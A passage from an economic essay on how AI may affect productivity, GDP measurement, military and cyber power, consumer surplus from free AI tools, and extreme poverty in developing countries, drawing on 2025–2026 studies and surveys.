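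The evidence on jobs is also mixed. A study reviewed in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that employment of American workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell 13% relative to other workers. Researchers in Denmark found a similar fall, but it wasn't linked to whether a worker's firm had adopted AI. This makes AI less likely to have been the main cause, at least in Denmark.

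### A delay or a small effect

One of economists' two main explanations for weak economic statistics at a time of fast technical progress is that firms need time to reorganize before the gains appear. Electricity is the classic case. Thomas Edison opened a power station in Manhattan in 1882, but American manufacturing productivity didn't surge until the 1920s. At first, factory owners replaced steam engines with electric motors and left everything else where it was. The large gains came after they redesigned the factory floor around electric power.

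Computers followed a similar course. Messer (2026), in *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers*, recalls the economist Robert Solow's remark in July 1987 that one could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. US productivity growth picked up about a decade later. According to The Economist, much of the 1990s improvement came from retail, where companies used computers to rebuild their logistics and manage stock.

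Reorganizing can even make productivity look worse at first. A hospital that spends a year retraining nurses and rewriting its procedures pays for many hours of work that don't treat any extra patients. Statisticians don't count the new skills and procedures as output, so measured productivity falls, then rises once the investment increases output. Economists call this pattern the *productivity J-curve*.

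Messer, who has spent a decade building an AI company, expects AI to take five to eight years to show up in the productivity data, because each new technology has spread faster than the last. Counting from ChatGPT's release in November 2022, that would be between late 2027 and late 2030. The forecast is plausible but rests on few cases, and Messer has a commercial interest in AI spreading quickly.

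The other explanation is that AI's effects will stay small. Karger and colleagues cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that AI would add about 0.07 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth. Acemoglu argued that most tasks AI could affect either had little value or could not yet be automated reliably. Other estimates are higher. The OECD, a research body for mostly rich countries, expects AI to add 0.4–1.3 percentage points a year to labor productivity growth over ten years in the countries where AI can affect the most work.

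These estimates depend on which tasks AI can do cheaply and reliably, and AI can now do many that it couldn't in 2024. That weakens Acemoglu's number more than it weakens the argument behind it, because a nurse's or roofer's most valuable tasks may still be ones AI can't do.

Current figures fit both explanations: AI's effect on productivity may be delayed, or it may be small. Better evidence will come from the firms that use AI most. If productivity grows faster at computing and publishing companies than elsewhere, the case for a delay gets stronger, since other industries could follow once they reorganize. If those companies use AI heavily for years and their productivity still grows at an ordinary rate, a small effect becomes more likely.

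A delay in AI's economic effects need not end in an explosion. In the BLS figures, labor productivity grew 2.2% a year from 1990 to 2000 and 2.7% from 2000 to 2007, then slowed to 1.5% from 2007 to 2019. Computers brought a useful boost after a long wait, but it didn't last. The best reason to expect far more from AI is that it may eventually do whole jobs instead of helping people do them.

These figures show how slowly the economy has absorbed the AI of the past few years. They don't measure the lag in these scenarios, which hasn't started. More capable AI might need less reorganization, because a system that can do a job the way a person does could fit into an existing office. But it would face the same shortage of electricians and wait for building permits.

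### An AI sector that grows 27-fold a year

AI's effect on the economy may look weak partly because of how statisticians measure output. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) estimates that the US AI sector was worth about $250 billion in 2025, roughly the revenue of US airlines. It finds that the sector grew about 2,600% in a year after adjusting for quality, but almost none of this growth appears in GDP.

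They arrive at these numbers in four steps:

1. They start from the electricity that US AI data centers use. From the power that each type of chip draws, they work out how many hours the chips ran, then multiply by the price of renting them. This gives computing worth $37 billion in 2023, $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025.
2. They assume that half of the computing serves users and the other half goes into training and developing models. Companies reveal very little about the real split.
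3. They adjust for quality. For the half that serves users, they track the lowest price of any model that reaches a given score on tests. The price per token falls about 97% a year, but models also write longer answers each year, so the price of the same result falls 94%. A dollar therefore buys about 16 times as much as a year earlier. For training, the same computing goes about three times as far each year.
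4. They treat AI as if it were an island that trades with the human economy. They add the value of training ($110 billion in 2025) to the value of AI services ($164 billion), then subtract the electricity ($12 billion) and human labor ($11 billion) that the island has to import.

In dollars, the sector grew about 145% a year. The rest of the 27-fold increase comes from falling prices. As with earlier computing, output grew rapidly while prices fell, so the sector stayed a small part of GDP. AI is also mostly an input to other products, such as an accounting firm's services, and GDP counts only the final product.

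The 27-fold figure is a reasonable measure of how much AI the country can produce at a fixed test score, but it overstates what that AI is worth. At 2023 prices, the sector's output in 2025 would have been worth $31 trillion, more than everything the United States produced in 2023. Nobody would have bought that much AI at those prices. As AI gets cheaper, people use it for things they wouldn't have paid for before, such as a tenth draft of an email.

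The choice of prices makes a large difference even within one year. In 2024 the sector was about a third of 1% of GDP. A 27-fold increase would add about 9% to GDP at 2024 prices, but less than 1% at 2025 prices. BEA normally averages growth at the old and new prices. Korinek and McKelvey's upper limit for 2025 is 4 percentage points, which lies between those two figures. It assumes that every improvement in AI passed fully into the goods and services people buy.

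They don't claim that the true effect was anywhere near this limit. Earlier researchers looked for large hidden gains from the internet and found that mismeasurement was real but too small to explain slow productivity growth. Korinek and McKelvey think AI could eventually be different, because it may replace human workers, whereas earlier technologies only made them more productive. Buyers would then compare the price of AI with a human wage instead of with last year's AI. The price might stop falling so fast, and growth that GDP had not captured could show up in it quite suddenly.

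That is a good reason to collect better statistics on AI, but it doesn't explain away the slow growth of everything else. Official figures measure new homes, electricity and tons of wheat far better than they measure digital services, and adjusting for the quality of AI would not raise the number of homes built. If anything, the estimate makes the economy look more lopsided, because AI output multiplies each year while physical output changes by a few percent.

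### What forecasters expect

In March 2026, Karger and colleagues, a team that includes economists from the Chicago Fed and the Forecasting Research Institute, published a survey on AI's future effects. They surveyed academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, the general public, and "superforecasters", people with a proven record of accurate predictions. The median respondent in every group expected large advances in AI by 2030 but annual GDP growth of only 2.5%. Typical official and private forecasts were 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run.

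The survey described three levels of AI ability that the world might reach by 2030.

| Scenario | Research and office work | Robots and vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | AI does half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day | Robots unload dishwashers in some homes |
| Moderate | AI does almost all freelance software jobs that take five days; automated laboratories quickly improve solar cells | Robots wash dishes as fast as people; robotaxis drive anywhere people can |
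| Rapid | AI outperforms all freelance software engineers, paralegals and clerical workers; research that took years takes months or days | Robots can help in any home or factory in the world |

AI counted as having an ability only if it was as cheap and reliable as a person. On average, economists gave a 61% chance to the moderate or rapid scenario.

Even in the rapid scenario, economists expected annual growth of 3.5% by 2050, and the experts as a whole expected about 4%. They also expected the share of adults who work or look for work to fall from 62% to 55%, with AI causing about half of the fall. An economy that grew 4% a year for 20 years would end up a third larger than one that grew 2.5% a year. That would be a big gain, but surprisingly small for a world in which robots can work in any factory. The Anthropic Institute's middle scenario has faster growth than this in 2030 without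 such robots.

Respondents gave sensible reasons for caution, including slow adoption, an aging population, infrastructure shortages and the history of earlier technologies. Those reasons are strongest when the future resembles the past. A forecast made in 1750 from past growth would have missed the Industrial Revolution. But people have also predicted many economic revolutions that never came, and a forecaster who dismissed every such prediction would have an excellent record.

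Superforecasters also earned their reputation on questions that resolve within a few years and resemble earlier ones. Nobody has a record of predicting what happens after AI surpasses people at most work. Todd scored recent forecasts and found that expert forecasters had underestimated AI progress, but those forecasts were about what AI can do, so the result is little evidence on whether experts also underestimate AI's effect on growth. The agreement among the five groups is weaker evidence than it seems, because they all saw the same decades of 2% growth.

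Economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues made similar forecasts until they were asked to assume rapid AI progress, when their forecasts diverged. Differences over how very capable AI would affect the economy explained more of the experts' disagreement about the long run than differences over how fast AI would improve. Faster progress inside AI companies therefore wouldn't resolve that disagreement.

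It is also hard to infer a forecast for a lopsided takeoff from these scenarios, because it would combine the rapid scenario's research with the slow scenario's robots. Karger and colleagues told respondents that progress might be uneven, but asked them to pick the scenario that fit best overall. Since economists expected growth of 3.5% with excellent robots, they would presumably expect less without them.

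## Military power and digital goods as likely early gains

A growth forecast for the whole economy can hide large differences between fields. Even if medicine and construction barely speed up, some fields could advance almost as fast as AI research. These fields need few materials, people can quickly check whether something works, and a single buyer or a free download can put a new product into use without waiting for millions of firms to adopt it.

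| Field | What it needs besides thinking | Time to check a result | Who has to adopt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Computing power | Days to months | Anyone who reads the proof |
| Software | Computing power | Seconds to weeks | Anyone who downloads it |
| Cyber operations | Computing power and a way into the target | Hours to months | One agency |
| Weapons | Factories, materials, trained crews | Months to years | One government |
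| Medicines | Laboratories, patients, factories | Years | Regulators, hospitals and doctors |
| Housing | Land, materials, building crews | Months to years | Thousands of builders and local authorities |

The times are rough estimates. Weapons have the advantage of a single buyer, but they depend on physical production almost as much as housing does.

### Power as the prize

Governments may want to automate AI research, chip design, cyber operations and weapons research first, even if other uses of AI would do more for GDP. Military strength is relative, and a government that falls behind its rivals could lose a war or have to give in to threats. A small military advantage can be worth far more to a government than a similar improvement in washing machines is to consumers. Governments can also pay for projects that no company would find profitable, keep them secret, and order their own forces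 to use the results.

Erdil and Barnett expect AI to be used wherever it earns the most, which is mostly in ordinary work. This may be true for companies but not for governments. But private companies own the leading AI systems, and they earn money from businesses as well as militaries. A government that wanted their computing power for weapons research would have to outbid other customers or use its legal powers to get priority.

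Chan and colleagues argue that a state could use an intelligence explosion to turn a modest military lead into a decisive one. Suppose two countries' AI improves along the same path, with one country six months behind. If progress becomes ten times as fast, that six-month gap amounts to five years of progress at today's pace. Chan and colleagues warn that rivals who foresee such a gap might attack, or threaten to, before it opens.

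But the leader would have only six months to use that advantage. A five-year lead in software could matter in that time because software can be used immediately, but the same lead in aircraft design probably couldn't, since the rival would have equally good designs before the leader had built many aircraft.

Recent leads in AI have also been short. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. Five weeks later, Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported that an OpenAI model seemed just as good in outside tests at finding software flaws and writing programs to exploit them. According to CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, most assessments suggest that China already has similar abilities or will have them in slightly less than a year. Companies may keep better models private,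 so the actual leads could be longer. But an explosion would have to be very fast or very well hidden for a lead of less than a year to settle a conflict.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the spread of AI abilities to other countries could preserve the balance of power, and that progress in fields that favor defense could even make the world more stable.

### Cyber operations

A lead in AI would be easiest to use in cyber operations, because an attack consists mostly of software and skilled work. But cyberattacks have so far had less effect on wars than many experts predicted. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) points out that they played a fairly modest role after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. A sophisticated attack takes months of planning and thousands of hours of labor, so it is hard to have one ready when the army needs it.

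*Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (Sulmeyer, 2026) gives three reasons why cyber operations have rarely had broad, lasting effects. Attackers can't confidently predict the effects, complicated secrecy rules hinder them, and they have too few experts. Sulmeyer expects AI to help mainly with the shortage of experts. An operation that needs 5,000 hours of skilled labor would keep ten people busy for about three months. A thousand AI agents of equal skill could supply the same hours in an afternoon, although the operation would take longer because some steps have to wait for others.

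The models of 2026 had begun to supply some of this labor. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the British government's AI Security Institute reports a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was less clear. Early users told Axios that people still had to direct these models and check their work.

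The same progress helps people with little training. In an earlier study by the research organization RAND, people who used AI did not do significantly better at hacking tasks than people without it. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) finds that the AI of April 2026 makes hacking abilities much more widely available, even to people without special expertise. Wider access makes cyberattacks more dangerous overall, but also makes it harder for one state to keep a decisive lead.

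Defenders can use AI too. *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks* (Galvin, 2026) summarizes the US National Academies' view that AI will raise the risk in the near term but could improve security in the long run, given enough investment and coordination. Chan and colleagues think attack and defense could both move at the speed of AI. That seems right for finding flaws and writing fixes, but less so for installing them. A water company may have to wait months before it can safely shut down a pump controller to update it, which gives attackers more time to exploit the flaw.

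A serious strategic cyberattack is therefore becoming more plausible, but a decisive victory by cyberattack is much more speculative, because AI helps less with Sulmeyer's other two problems and an army still has to take and hold territory.

### Twelve years for a weapon

Other weapons take much longer to reach the armed forces. The costliest US weapons programs now take more than 12 years on average to deliver a usable capability, according to the *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The Defense Department also has a faster route, which should take five years. But 18 of the 40 programs that joined it between 2018 and 2025 relied on technologies that weren't ready, and GAO found that several had ended without producing anything troops could use.

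AI researchers could help with technology that isn't ready, which would probably shorten part of the 12 years. Engineers would still have to test prototypes, companies would have to build production lines, and crews would have to train. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) cites the Army's failed effort to give soldiers augmented-reality headsets as an example of programs that waste money and often fail to deliver. *AI 2027* relies on similar glasses to let AI systems direct factory workers.

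Cheap drones are probably the best candidate for a fast military buildup, since factories can make them in large numbers and designers can change them often. The Pentagon wants to combine its scattered drone programs under a new Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that officials want the command to begin operating by October 1, 2027. Their first deadlines, in December and January, are for defining military careers in robotics, discussing legal powers with Congress and choosing a commander.

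The plan supports the claim that governments give autonomous weapons high priority. But October is when a new organization is due to start work, and that depends partly on Congress. If Congress doesn't act, the memo allows the defense secretary to delegate existing powers. Neither step would increase the number of drones factories can make.

### Arms and living standards in wartime America

Arms production can grow much faster when a government puts it ahead of almost everything else. The clearest example is the United States in the Second World War. The table uses figures from *War Production in 1944* (1945) by the War Production Board, the agency that directed American industry during the war.

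| Billions of dollars | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munitions (1943 prices) | 8.5 | 31.6 | 56.4 | 61.3 |
| All consumer spending (1939 prices) | 69.7 | 67.0 | 66.6 | 68.3 |
| Food (1939 prices) | 15.6 | 15.5 | 15.0 | 15.5 |
| Durable goods, such as cars (1939 prices) | 6.0 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 2.3 |

Munitions output rose more than sevenfold in three years while consumer spending fell 2%. War output of all kinds rose by $44 billion in 1939 prices, with $24 billion coming from growth in total output and $20 billion from a fall in nonwar output. Little of that fall was in measured household consumption. *Guns and Ice Cream*, a fairly positive essay on the war economy, notes that civilian investment fell to about a third of its prewar level.

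Historians disagree about whether civilian living standards rose during the war, but any rise was far smaller than the boom in arms production. Official figures in *Guns and Ice Cream* put consumption per person 5% higher in 1944 than in 1940. A column at the economics website VoxEU argues that these figures miss lower quality, the difficulty of getting rationed goods, and goods that disappeared from shops. When corrected for true prices, consumption per person was below its 1940 level throughout the war.

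The buildup still needed an enormous amount of physical work. Spending on new buildings and equipment peaked in 1942, two years before munitions output did. The War Production Board concluded that the history of war production was one of breaking bottlenecks. Once factories had enough machine tools, they ran short of metal, and then of parts such as bearings and valves. During the first 20 months after the United States entered the war, more items were behind schedule than on schedule.

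World War II shows that a government can raise arms output several times over in a few years without raising living standards. It is weaker evidence about a lopsided takeoff, in which research would improve first. The United States began its buildup with idle factories and workers, with unemployment at 9.5% in 1940. Until capable robots were common, a modern buildup would have to take many of its electricians, machinists and materials from housing and other civilian work, which could make the lag longer for ordinary goods.

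Military production also wouldn't necessarily help civilians later. In *World War II and the Growth of U.S. Potential Output*, Field (2018) argues that the mass production of ships and aircraft had little relevance to the postwar economy, because nobody needed that mix of goods again. Some research did carry over, including work on radar and microwaves.

### Proofs and programs

Mathematics advanced greatly in 2026 without a comparable change in the material world. Engineers had used the equations of fluid flow for more than a century before OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, and the solution has not made pumps or aircraft work better. The proof required computing power but no new mines or factories, and anyone can copy it for almost nothing.

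A mathematical proof can become useful long after it is written. Number theory had few practical uses for centuries before it became the basis of internet encryption. But someone has to find the application, and if it involves a new machine, a company has to build it. A thousand new theorems could therefore be a huge gain for mathematics and still leave most people's lives unchanged for years.

Software reaches users sooner. It has become cheaper to make as AI has taken over more of the coding and has itself become cheaper. People can now afford to make and throw away small programs that once took a programmer days. A teacher can get an app that drills one student on fractions, and a landlord one that schedules repairs. The repairs still need a plumber, and because of limits like this, Jones and Tonetti find that even infinitely abundant software would raise output only slightly.

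### The value of free AI tools

Free software can benefit people a great deal without adding much to GDP. Economists measure this benefit as consumer surplus, the most people would have paid minus the price. Because a free chatbot's price is zero, the surplus is the full amount its users would have paid.

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, estimated the surplus from AI tools by asking American users whether they would give up the tools for a month in exchange for a sum chosen at random between $1 and $500. Each person saw only one offer. The share who accepted each amount shows how much users value the tools.

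In March 2026 the average user wanted $124.50 a month to give up generative AI, up from $98 in July 2025. Across 115 million users, that is a surplus of $172 billion a year, up from $116 billion. In *What is generative AI worth?*, Nguyen estimates an annual surplus of $183 billion as of July 2026, 58% more than a year earlier. The value per user fell slightly between March and July, so the latest growth came from new users.

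AI companies' revenue from consumers worldwide was about $14 billion in 2025. American users alone got roughly eight times that amount in consumer surplus.

The benefit is spread unequally among users, which the average doesn't show. The median user would have given up AI for $11.48 a month. If everyone valued it at that amount, the March surplus would be only about $16 billion. About 12% of respondents refused even $500, and a group of that size accounts for about half of the average. Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted no value above $500, so the true average could be higher. But respondents didn't have to act on their answers, and people may ask for more money in a survey than they would accept in reality.

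The $183 billion surplus is still small, equal to 1.6% of the roughly $11.3 trillion that American households spent in 2025. Its increase over the past year equaled about 0.6% of household spending, which is a respectable gain for one kind of product. But growth from new users is limited. If every American aged 18 to 64 used AI and valued it as much as the average user did in March, the surplus would be about $308 billion, or 2.7% of household spending. Further gains would have to come from AI that people value much more than today's.

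### Free goods in a household budget

The average American household spent $81,905 in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Expenditures--2025* (2026).

| Type of spending | Share of budget |
|---|---|
| Housing | 33.9% |
| Transportation | 16.5% |
| Food | 13.0% |
| Personal insurance and pensions | 12.4% |
| Health care | 7.9% |
| Entertainment | 5.0% |
| Education | 1.9% |
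| Reading | 0.1% |
| Everything else | 9.2% |

If free digital goods replaced all spending on entertainment, education and reading, the average household would save $5,781 and could buy about 7.6% more of everything else. This estimate is generous because entertainment includes pets and concert tickets. The saving might also buy less if builders couldn't add homes any faster, because families would use some of it to compete for the same homes, and rents would rise.

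The share of its budget that a household spends on a service limits how much money it can save when the price falls, but not how much value it can gain. A family that never paid for a private tutor saves nothing when an excellent one becomes free, yet its children may learn far more. Free legal advice could help a tenant keep an apartment. These benefits are large, and better AI could multiply them, but they wouldn't give the family a bigger home or a shorter commute.

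### Who would gain

Free digital goods could benefit rich and poor fairly evenly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that people with higher incomes value AI only slightly more, and that college education makes no clear difference. In March, the average user's surplus was about $1,500 a year, which equals 3.9% of a household's spending in the poorest fifth and 0.9% in the richest. How often people use AI matters much more than income, so people who rarely use it would gain little.

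Owners of scarce material goods could also gain. If digital goods became nearly free while housing stayed scarce, landlords would receive some of the money that tenants saved. Shareholders in AI companies would benefit too, though the gap between revenue and surplus suggests that competition passes much of the value to users.

A free proof helps mathematicians in any country. Military power is harder to share because one state's advantage makes its rivals less secure. Access to the most capable models may also depend on permission. Axios reported that in spring 2026 companies and governments around the world were eager to get the strongest cyber models.

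Power could also become more unequal within a country. Chan and colleagues warn that automating important government work would reduce the number of people whose cooperation a leader needs to seize or keep power. In the last year of the Second World War, 18% of the American labor force was in the military and another 22% made munitions. Unemployment fell below 2%, many Black Americans moved to better jobs, and families built up savings. A modern drone program would still need factory workers until robots could replace them, but a cyber force of AI agents would need very few people.

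## Poverty when AI gains stay in research and digital goods

Free digital goods would save the world's poorest people much less money than they would save the average American household, because the poorest spend most of their money on food. A boom in research and digital goods could still raise their earnings, make some imports cheaper, or create wealth that other people share with them. Sharing could help the most, but it depends more on political and personal choices than on how much AI produces.

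### What the poorest people buy

The World Bank's *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026) defines extreme poverty as living on less than $3.00 a day in 2021 purchasing power parity terms, meaning less than $3.00 would have bought in the United States that year. According to the report, 811 million people live below that line in 2026, about one in ten, the same rate as in 2019. By 2030, the World Bank expects 87% of extremely poor people to live either in Sub-Saharan Africa or in places with conflict or fragile governments, or both.

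Most extremely poor people live well below the line of $3.00 a day. The World Bank's *The extreme poor are being left behind in a growing world* puts their average consumption at $1.95 a day, compared with $22 for the average person worldwide. Since 1990 the world average has risen about 70%, while the average for the extremely poor has risen only 10%. The 10% figure understates progress because anyone who gets above $3.00 is no longer counted in the group.

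Food takes most of such a budget. In *The Economic Lives of the Poor* (2007), the economists Abhijit Banerjee and Esther Duflo found that food typically made up 56–78% of consumption among rural households living on about a dollar a day. Shelter's share is harder to state because many rural families build their own homes and pay no rent. If food takes two-thirds, a person with $1.95 a day has about 65 cents left for everything else, including shelter, fuel, clothes, medicine and school.

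Making cognitive work cheaper lowers few of the costs poor households face. The price of maize, for example, depends on land, rain, fertilizer and transport. If a household spent 5% of its budget on services that AI made free, each person would gain about 10 cents a day and still be 95 cents below the poverty line.

AI could do more by raising what poor people earn. The World Bank finds that nearly all poor households have only one productive asset, their ability to work. Adults in these households are only 6 percentage points less likely to have work than other adults, but they earn far less. Raising their earnings toward those of comparable workers who aren't poor could cut extreme poverty by nearly half, while getting 75% of working-age adults in poor households into work would cut it by only a fifth. In the poorest countries, the near-term gains would come largely from more productive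 farms and family businesses, so AI's effect there would depend largely on whether its advice can help a small farm or a market stall earn more.

### Advice and tutoring

Weather forecasts are a promising case. A farmer who expects good rain can buy more seed and fertilizer, and one who expects a drought can avoid wasting money on them. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* describes an AI forecasting system in the Indian state of Telangana that led some smallholders to spend up to a third more on their farms, while others saved as much as $560 each. Those are the largest effects, so the average effect was probably smaller. But sending a forecast to another farmer costs almost nothing, and forecasts help farmers make better use of the land and labor they already have.

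AI business advice has had mixed results. Otis, Clarke and colleagues ran a five-month experiment with 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs for *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*. A random half got access over WhatsApp to a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 instructed to act as a Kenyan business adviser. The researchers detected no effect on average revenue or profit.

Otis and colleagues found that entrepreneurs who were already doing well improved by just over 15%, while those who were doing badly got about 8% worse. The two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they chose different suggestions and carried them out differently. If the groups were the same size, the average gain would be only about 3.5%, which could easily go undetected in a trial with 640 people.

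GPT-4 is now several generations old, and a better model might make fewer harmful suggestions or check whether an owner could afford to follow them. But it couldn't lend the owner money to buy stock. Some of the gains may also have come at competitors' expense. If every stall in a village gets the same good advice and customers have no more money to spend, the stalls mostly take sales from one another.

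Tutoring has produced a clearer gain. In *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues (2025) describe a randomized trial in Nigeria in which first-year senior secondary students used Microsoft Copilot, which ran on GPT-4, to study English for six weeks. They report that the students' scores rose by 0.31 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 62nd percentile.

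The Nigerian newspaper BusinessDay reported this as the equivalent of 1.5 to 2 years of regular schooling. That conversion implies that an ordinary year of school raises scores by only about 0.16–0.21 standard deviations, so the equivalent is large partly because students normally learn so little. The assessment in *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* also covered knowledge of AI and digital skills, which students could pick up just by using a chatbot. The effect is still large for a cheap six-week program. Any effect on poverty would come years later, when the students start earning.

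The trial also took place in a city, among teenagers who had reached senior secondary school. The World Bank reports that in rural Sub-Saharan Africa, nearly one-third of schools lack reliable electricity and more than two-thirds lack dependable internet. Across the region, almost nine in ten 10-year-olds can't read a simple text. The World Bank recommends building AI that talks over a basic phone, which could get around some of these barriers. For now, the people who could gain most from free expertise are among those least able to get it, and their share of the consumer surplus from AI is probably tiny.

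### Imports, minerals and call centers

AI could lower the price of imports such as phones, tools and solar lamps by making them cheaper to design, ship and sell. The effect would be small as long as factories and ships stayed much the same. If imports take up 10% of a poor household's budget and become 20% cheaper, the household saves about 2% of its budget. For someone living on $1.95 a day, that is about 4 cents a day.

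Exports could matter more. Developing countries mine many of the minerals that chips and data centers require, so an AI boom could bring some of these countries more foreign income. But mines employ relatively few people, and whether anyone else benefits depends on what the government does with its share of the income. Other countries could lose exports. The World Bank reports growing pressure on countries that host call centers and back offices for foreign companies, because AI can do more of that work. Call center workers are rarely extremely poor, but their wages often support relatives and local shops.

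### The cost of ending extreme poverty with cash

The most direct way for a lopsided boom to help poor people would be to transfer part of the new wealth to them through taxes or donations. If a government knew exactly how much each household consumed, it could pay each poor household just enough to reach the poverty line. The total would be the *poverty gap*, which was about 0.08% of world GDP in 2023 at the World Bank's older line of $2.15 a day in 2017 prices.

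No government has that information. Household surveys typically cover between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 people, and families might understate their consumption if their payments depended on it. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (Sahoo, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2026) therefore estimates what a realistic program would cost. It trains a statistical model on surveys from 34 countries, which are home to 76% of the world's extremely poor people. The model uses things an official can check, such as what a house is made of, to calculate payments to each household that are meant to shrink the poverty gap as much as possible for a given budget.

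Cutting the poverty rate in those countries from 13% to 1% would cost $211 billion a year. The table compares this figure with the costs of other methods, calculated from the ratios in the paper.

| Method | Yearly cost in the 34 countries |
|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge of every household (same reduction in the gap) | $53 billion |
| Payments based on observable signs of poverty | $211 billion |
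| One fixed payment for each household selected | $293 billion |
| Payments based only on where people live | $306 billion |
| The same payment for everyone within a country | $370 billion |
| A universal income equal to the poverty line | $1.1 trillion |

The realistic program costs four times as much as one with perfect knowledge because some money goes to households that only look poor and some poor households get more than they need. Cheap AI might help directly here by improving predictions and narrowing that difference. Halving the realistic program's cost would save over $100 billion a year. But the main shortage is good data. In Togo, using satellite images in place of survey data raised the cost by 18%, and the World Bank describes shortcomings in algorithms that used mobile phone records to identify poor people in Bangladesh.

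Sahoo and colleagues estimate that reducing extreme poverty to 1% worldwide would cost $304 billion a year, or 0.28% of world GDP. The newer $3.00 poverty line raises costs by 64% in their sample. If the same ratio holds worldwide, the program would cost about $500 billion a year, or a little under 0.5% of world GDP. The estimate assumes the money comes on top of existing aid. Running the program would cost far less than the payments.

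AI companies couldn't have paid the $304 billion in 2025. Korinek and McKelvey valued the US AI sector's output that year at about $250 billion, and most companies also had to pay for chips and staff. But the sector was growing about 145% a year in dollar terms. If that continued, its output would pass $3 trillion in 2028, and a 10% tax on it would cover the $304 billion. Growth that fast may well not last, but the sector could cover the sum without taking over the economy. A gift of wealth would have to be much larger than one year's payments, because a fund that earned 4% a year after inflation would need $7.6 trillion to pay $304 billion a year indefinitely.

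The world could already afford the program without AI, but it hasn't decided to transfer the money. At 3% growth, the world economy adds 0.28% to its yearly output in about five weeks. The program would also require only a modest amount of physical goods. Raising the average extremely poor person from $1.95 to $3.00 a day takes $1.05 a day, or about 10 cents a day for each person in the world, which is 0.5% of average consumption. Poor people would spend much of the money on food, so demand for food would rise by more than 0.5%, but meeting it wouldn't require robot factories.

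More AI wealth could make that decision easier, since a founder with a vast fortune can give most of it away and stay rich. It could also make governments less generous. In the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario for 2030, US unemployment reaches almost 12%, and voters might insist on keeping the tax revenue at home. A company's own government can tax it much more easily than a poor country can when its offices, owners and data centers are all outside that country.

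Getting money to people is also difficult. Mahler (2026) notes in *Extreme Poverty* that over half of the world's poor live in countries where poverty is rising, often because of conflict and weak governance. Phone payments can reach some people in war zones, but they can't reopen markets that fighting has closed. Where markets work, cash transfers have greatly expanded local economies, according to studies cited by Sahoo and colleagues, who leave this benefit out of their estimate. They also note that transfers on such a large scale could affect a country's economy in other ways.

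### Catching up or falling further behind

*The Next Great Divergence* (2026), an article from the United Nations Development Programme, compares AI with the steam engine. In 1800 most countries were poor and incomes varied little between regions. By 1900, industrial countries were far richer than the rest. The article warns that AI could widen the gap between countries again, because rich countries have the electricity, computing and skills to benefit first, while poorer countries are less able to cope with lost jobs and other disruption.

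UNDP's *AI risks sparking a new era of divergence* (2025) draws its evidence mainly from Asia and the Pacific, where about a quarter of people are offline and fewer than one in five rural residents can do a basic spreadsheet calculation. The argument that AI could widen gaps between countries may be stronger for Sub-Saharan Africa, where more people are extremely poor and fewer have electricity. But poor countries could gain from AI and still fall further behind. The report estimates that AI could raise annual growth in Asia and the Pacific by about 2 percentage points.

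The World Bank argues that poorer countries could use AI to catch up with richer ones. Lower-income countries began to use steam engines widely about 80 years after rich ones did, electricity about 40 years after, and computers and the internet about 20 years after. ChatGPT spread much faster, and middle-income countries accounted for half of its traffic within six months of its release. Developing countries also have few doctors, teachers and farm advisers, so software that supplies expertise could be worth more there than where experts are plentiful. These countries can adapt free models to local languages without spending billions to train their own.

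The World Bank's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026) suggests that AI could let developing countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century. It estimates that generative AI could noticeably raise productivity in 16.2% of jobs in developing countries, close to the 18.7% in rich ones. About 4.5% of jobs in developing countries are at risk of automation, compared with 14.2% in rich ones.

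The promise of a century's progress in a decade depends on governments quickly improving power supplies, internet access, skills and institutions. These are slow, physical or political tasks, much like the weak links that hold back growth elsewhere. The World Bank also acknowledges that clear evidence of AI speeding up economic growth is hard to find. Its figures show a sharp divide in AI use among developing countries.

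| Countries, by income | Internet users who had adopted ChatGPT by April 2025 |
|---|---|
| High | nearly 25% |
| Upper-middle | 5.8% |
| Lower-middle | 4.7% |
| Low | 0.7% |

These percentages leave out everyone without internet access, so the gap across whole populations is wider. UNDP's *The Next Great Divergence* puts AI tool use in many low-income countries at close to 5%. Use may have grown between the two estimates, or the two organizations may have measured different things. Catching up looks plausible for middle-income countries with good phone networks, but much less so for the places where most extremely poor people will live in 2030.

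If AI gains stayed in research and digital goods, the gap in material living standards between rich and poor countries might not widen much at first, because rich countries would also be waiting for more houses and cheaper energy. The greater danger would come when the gains reached the physical economy. If robots made factory goods in rich countries more cheaply than people could make them anywhere, poor countries would lose factory exports as a route out of poverty, one that worked well in East Asia. Households whose only asset is their labor would then depend on transfers, cheap goods from abroad, or getting robots of their own.

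### How the lag changes the value of long programs

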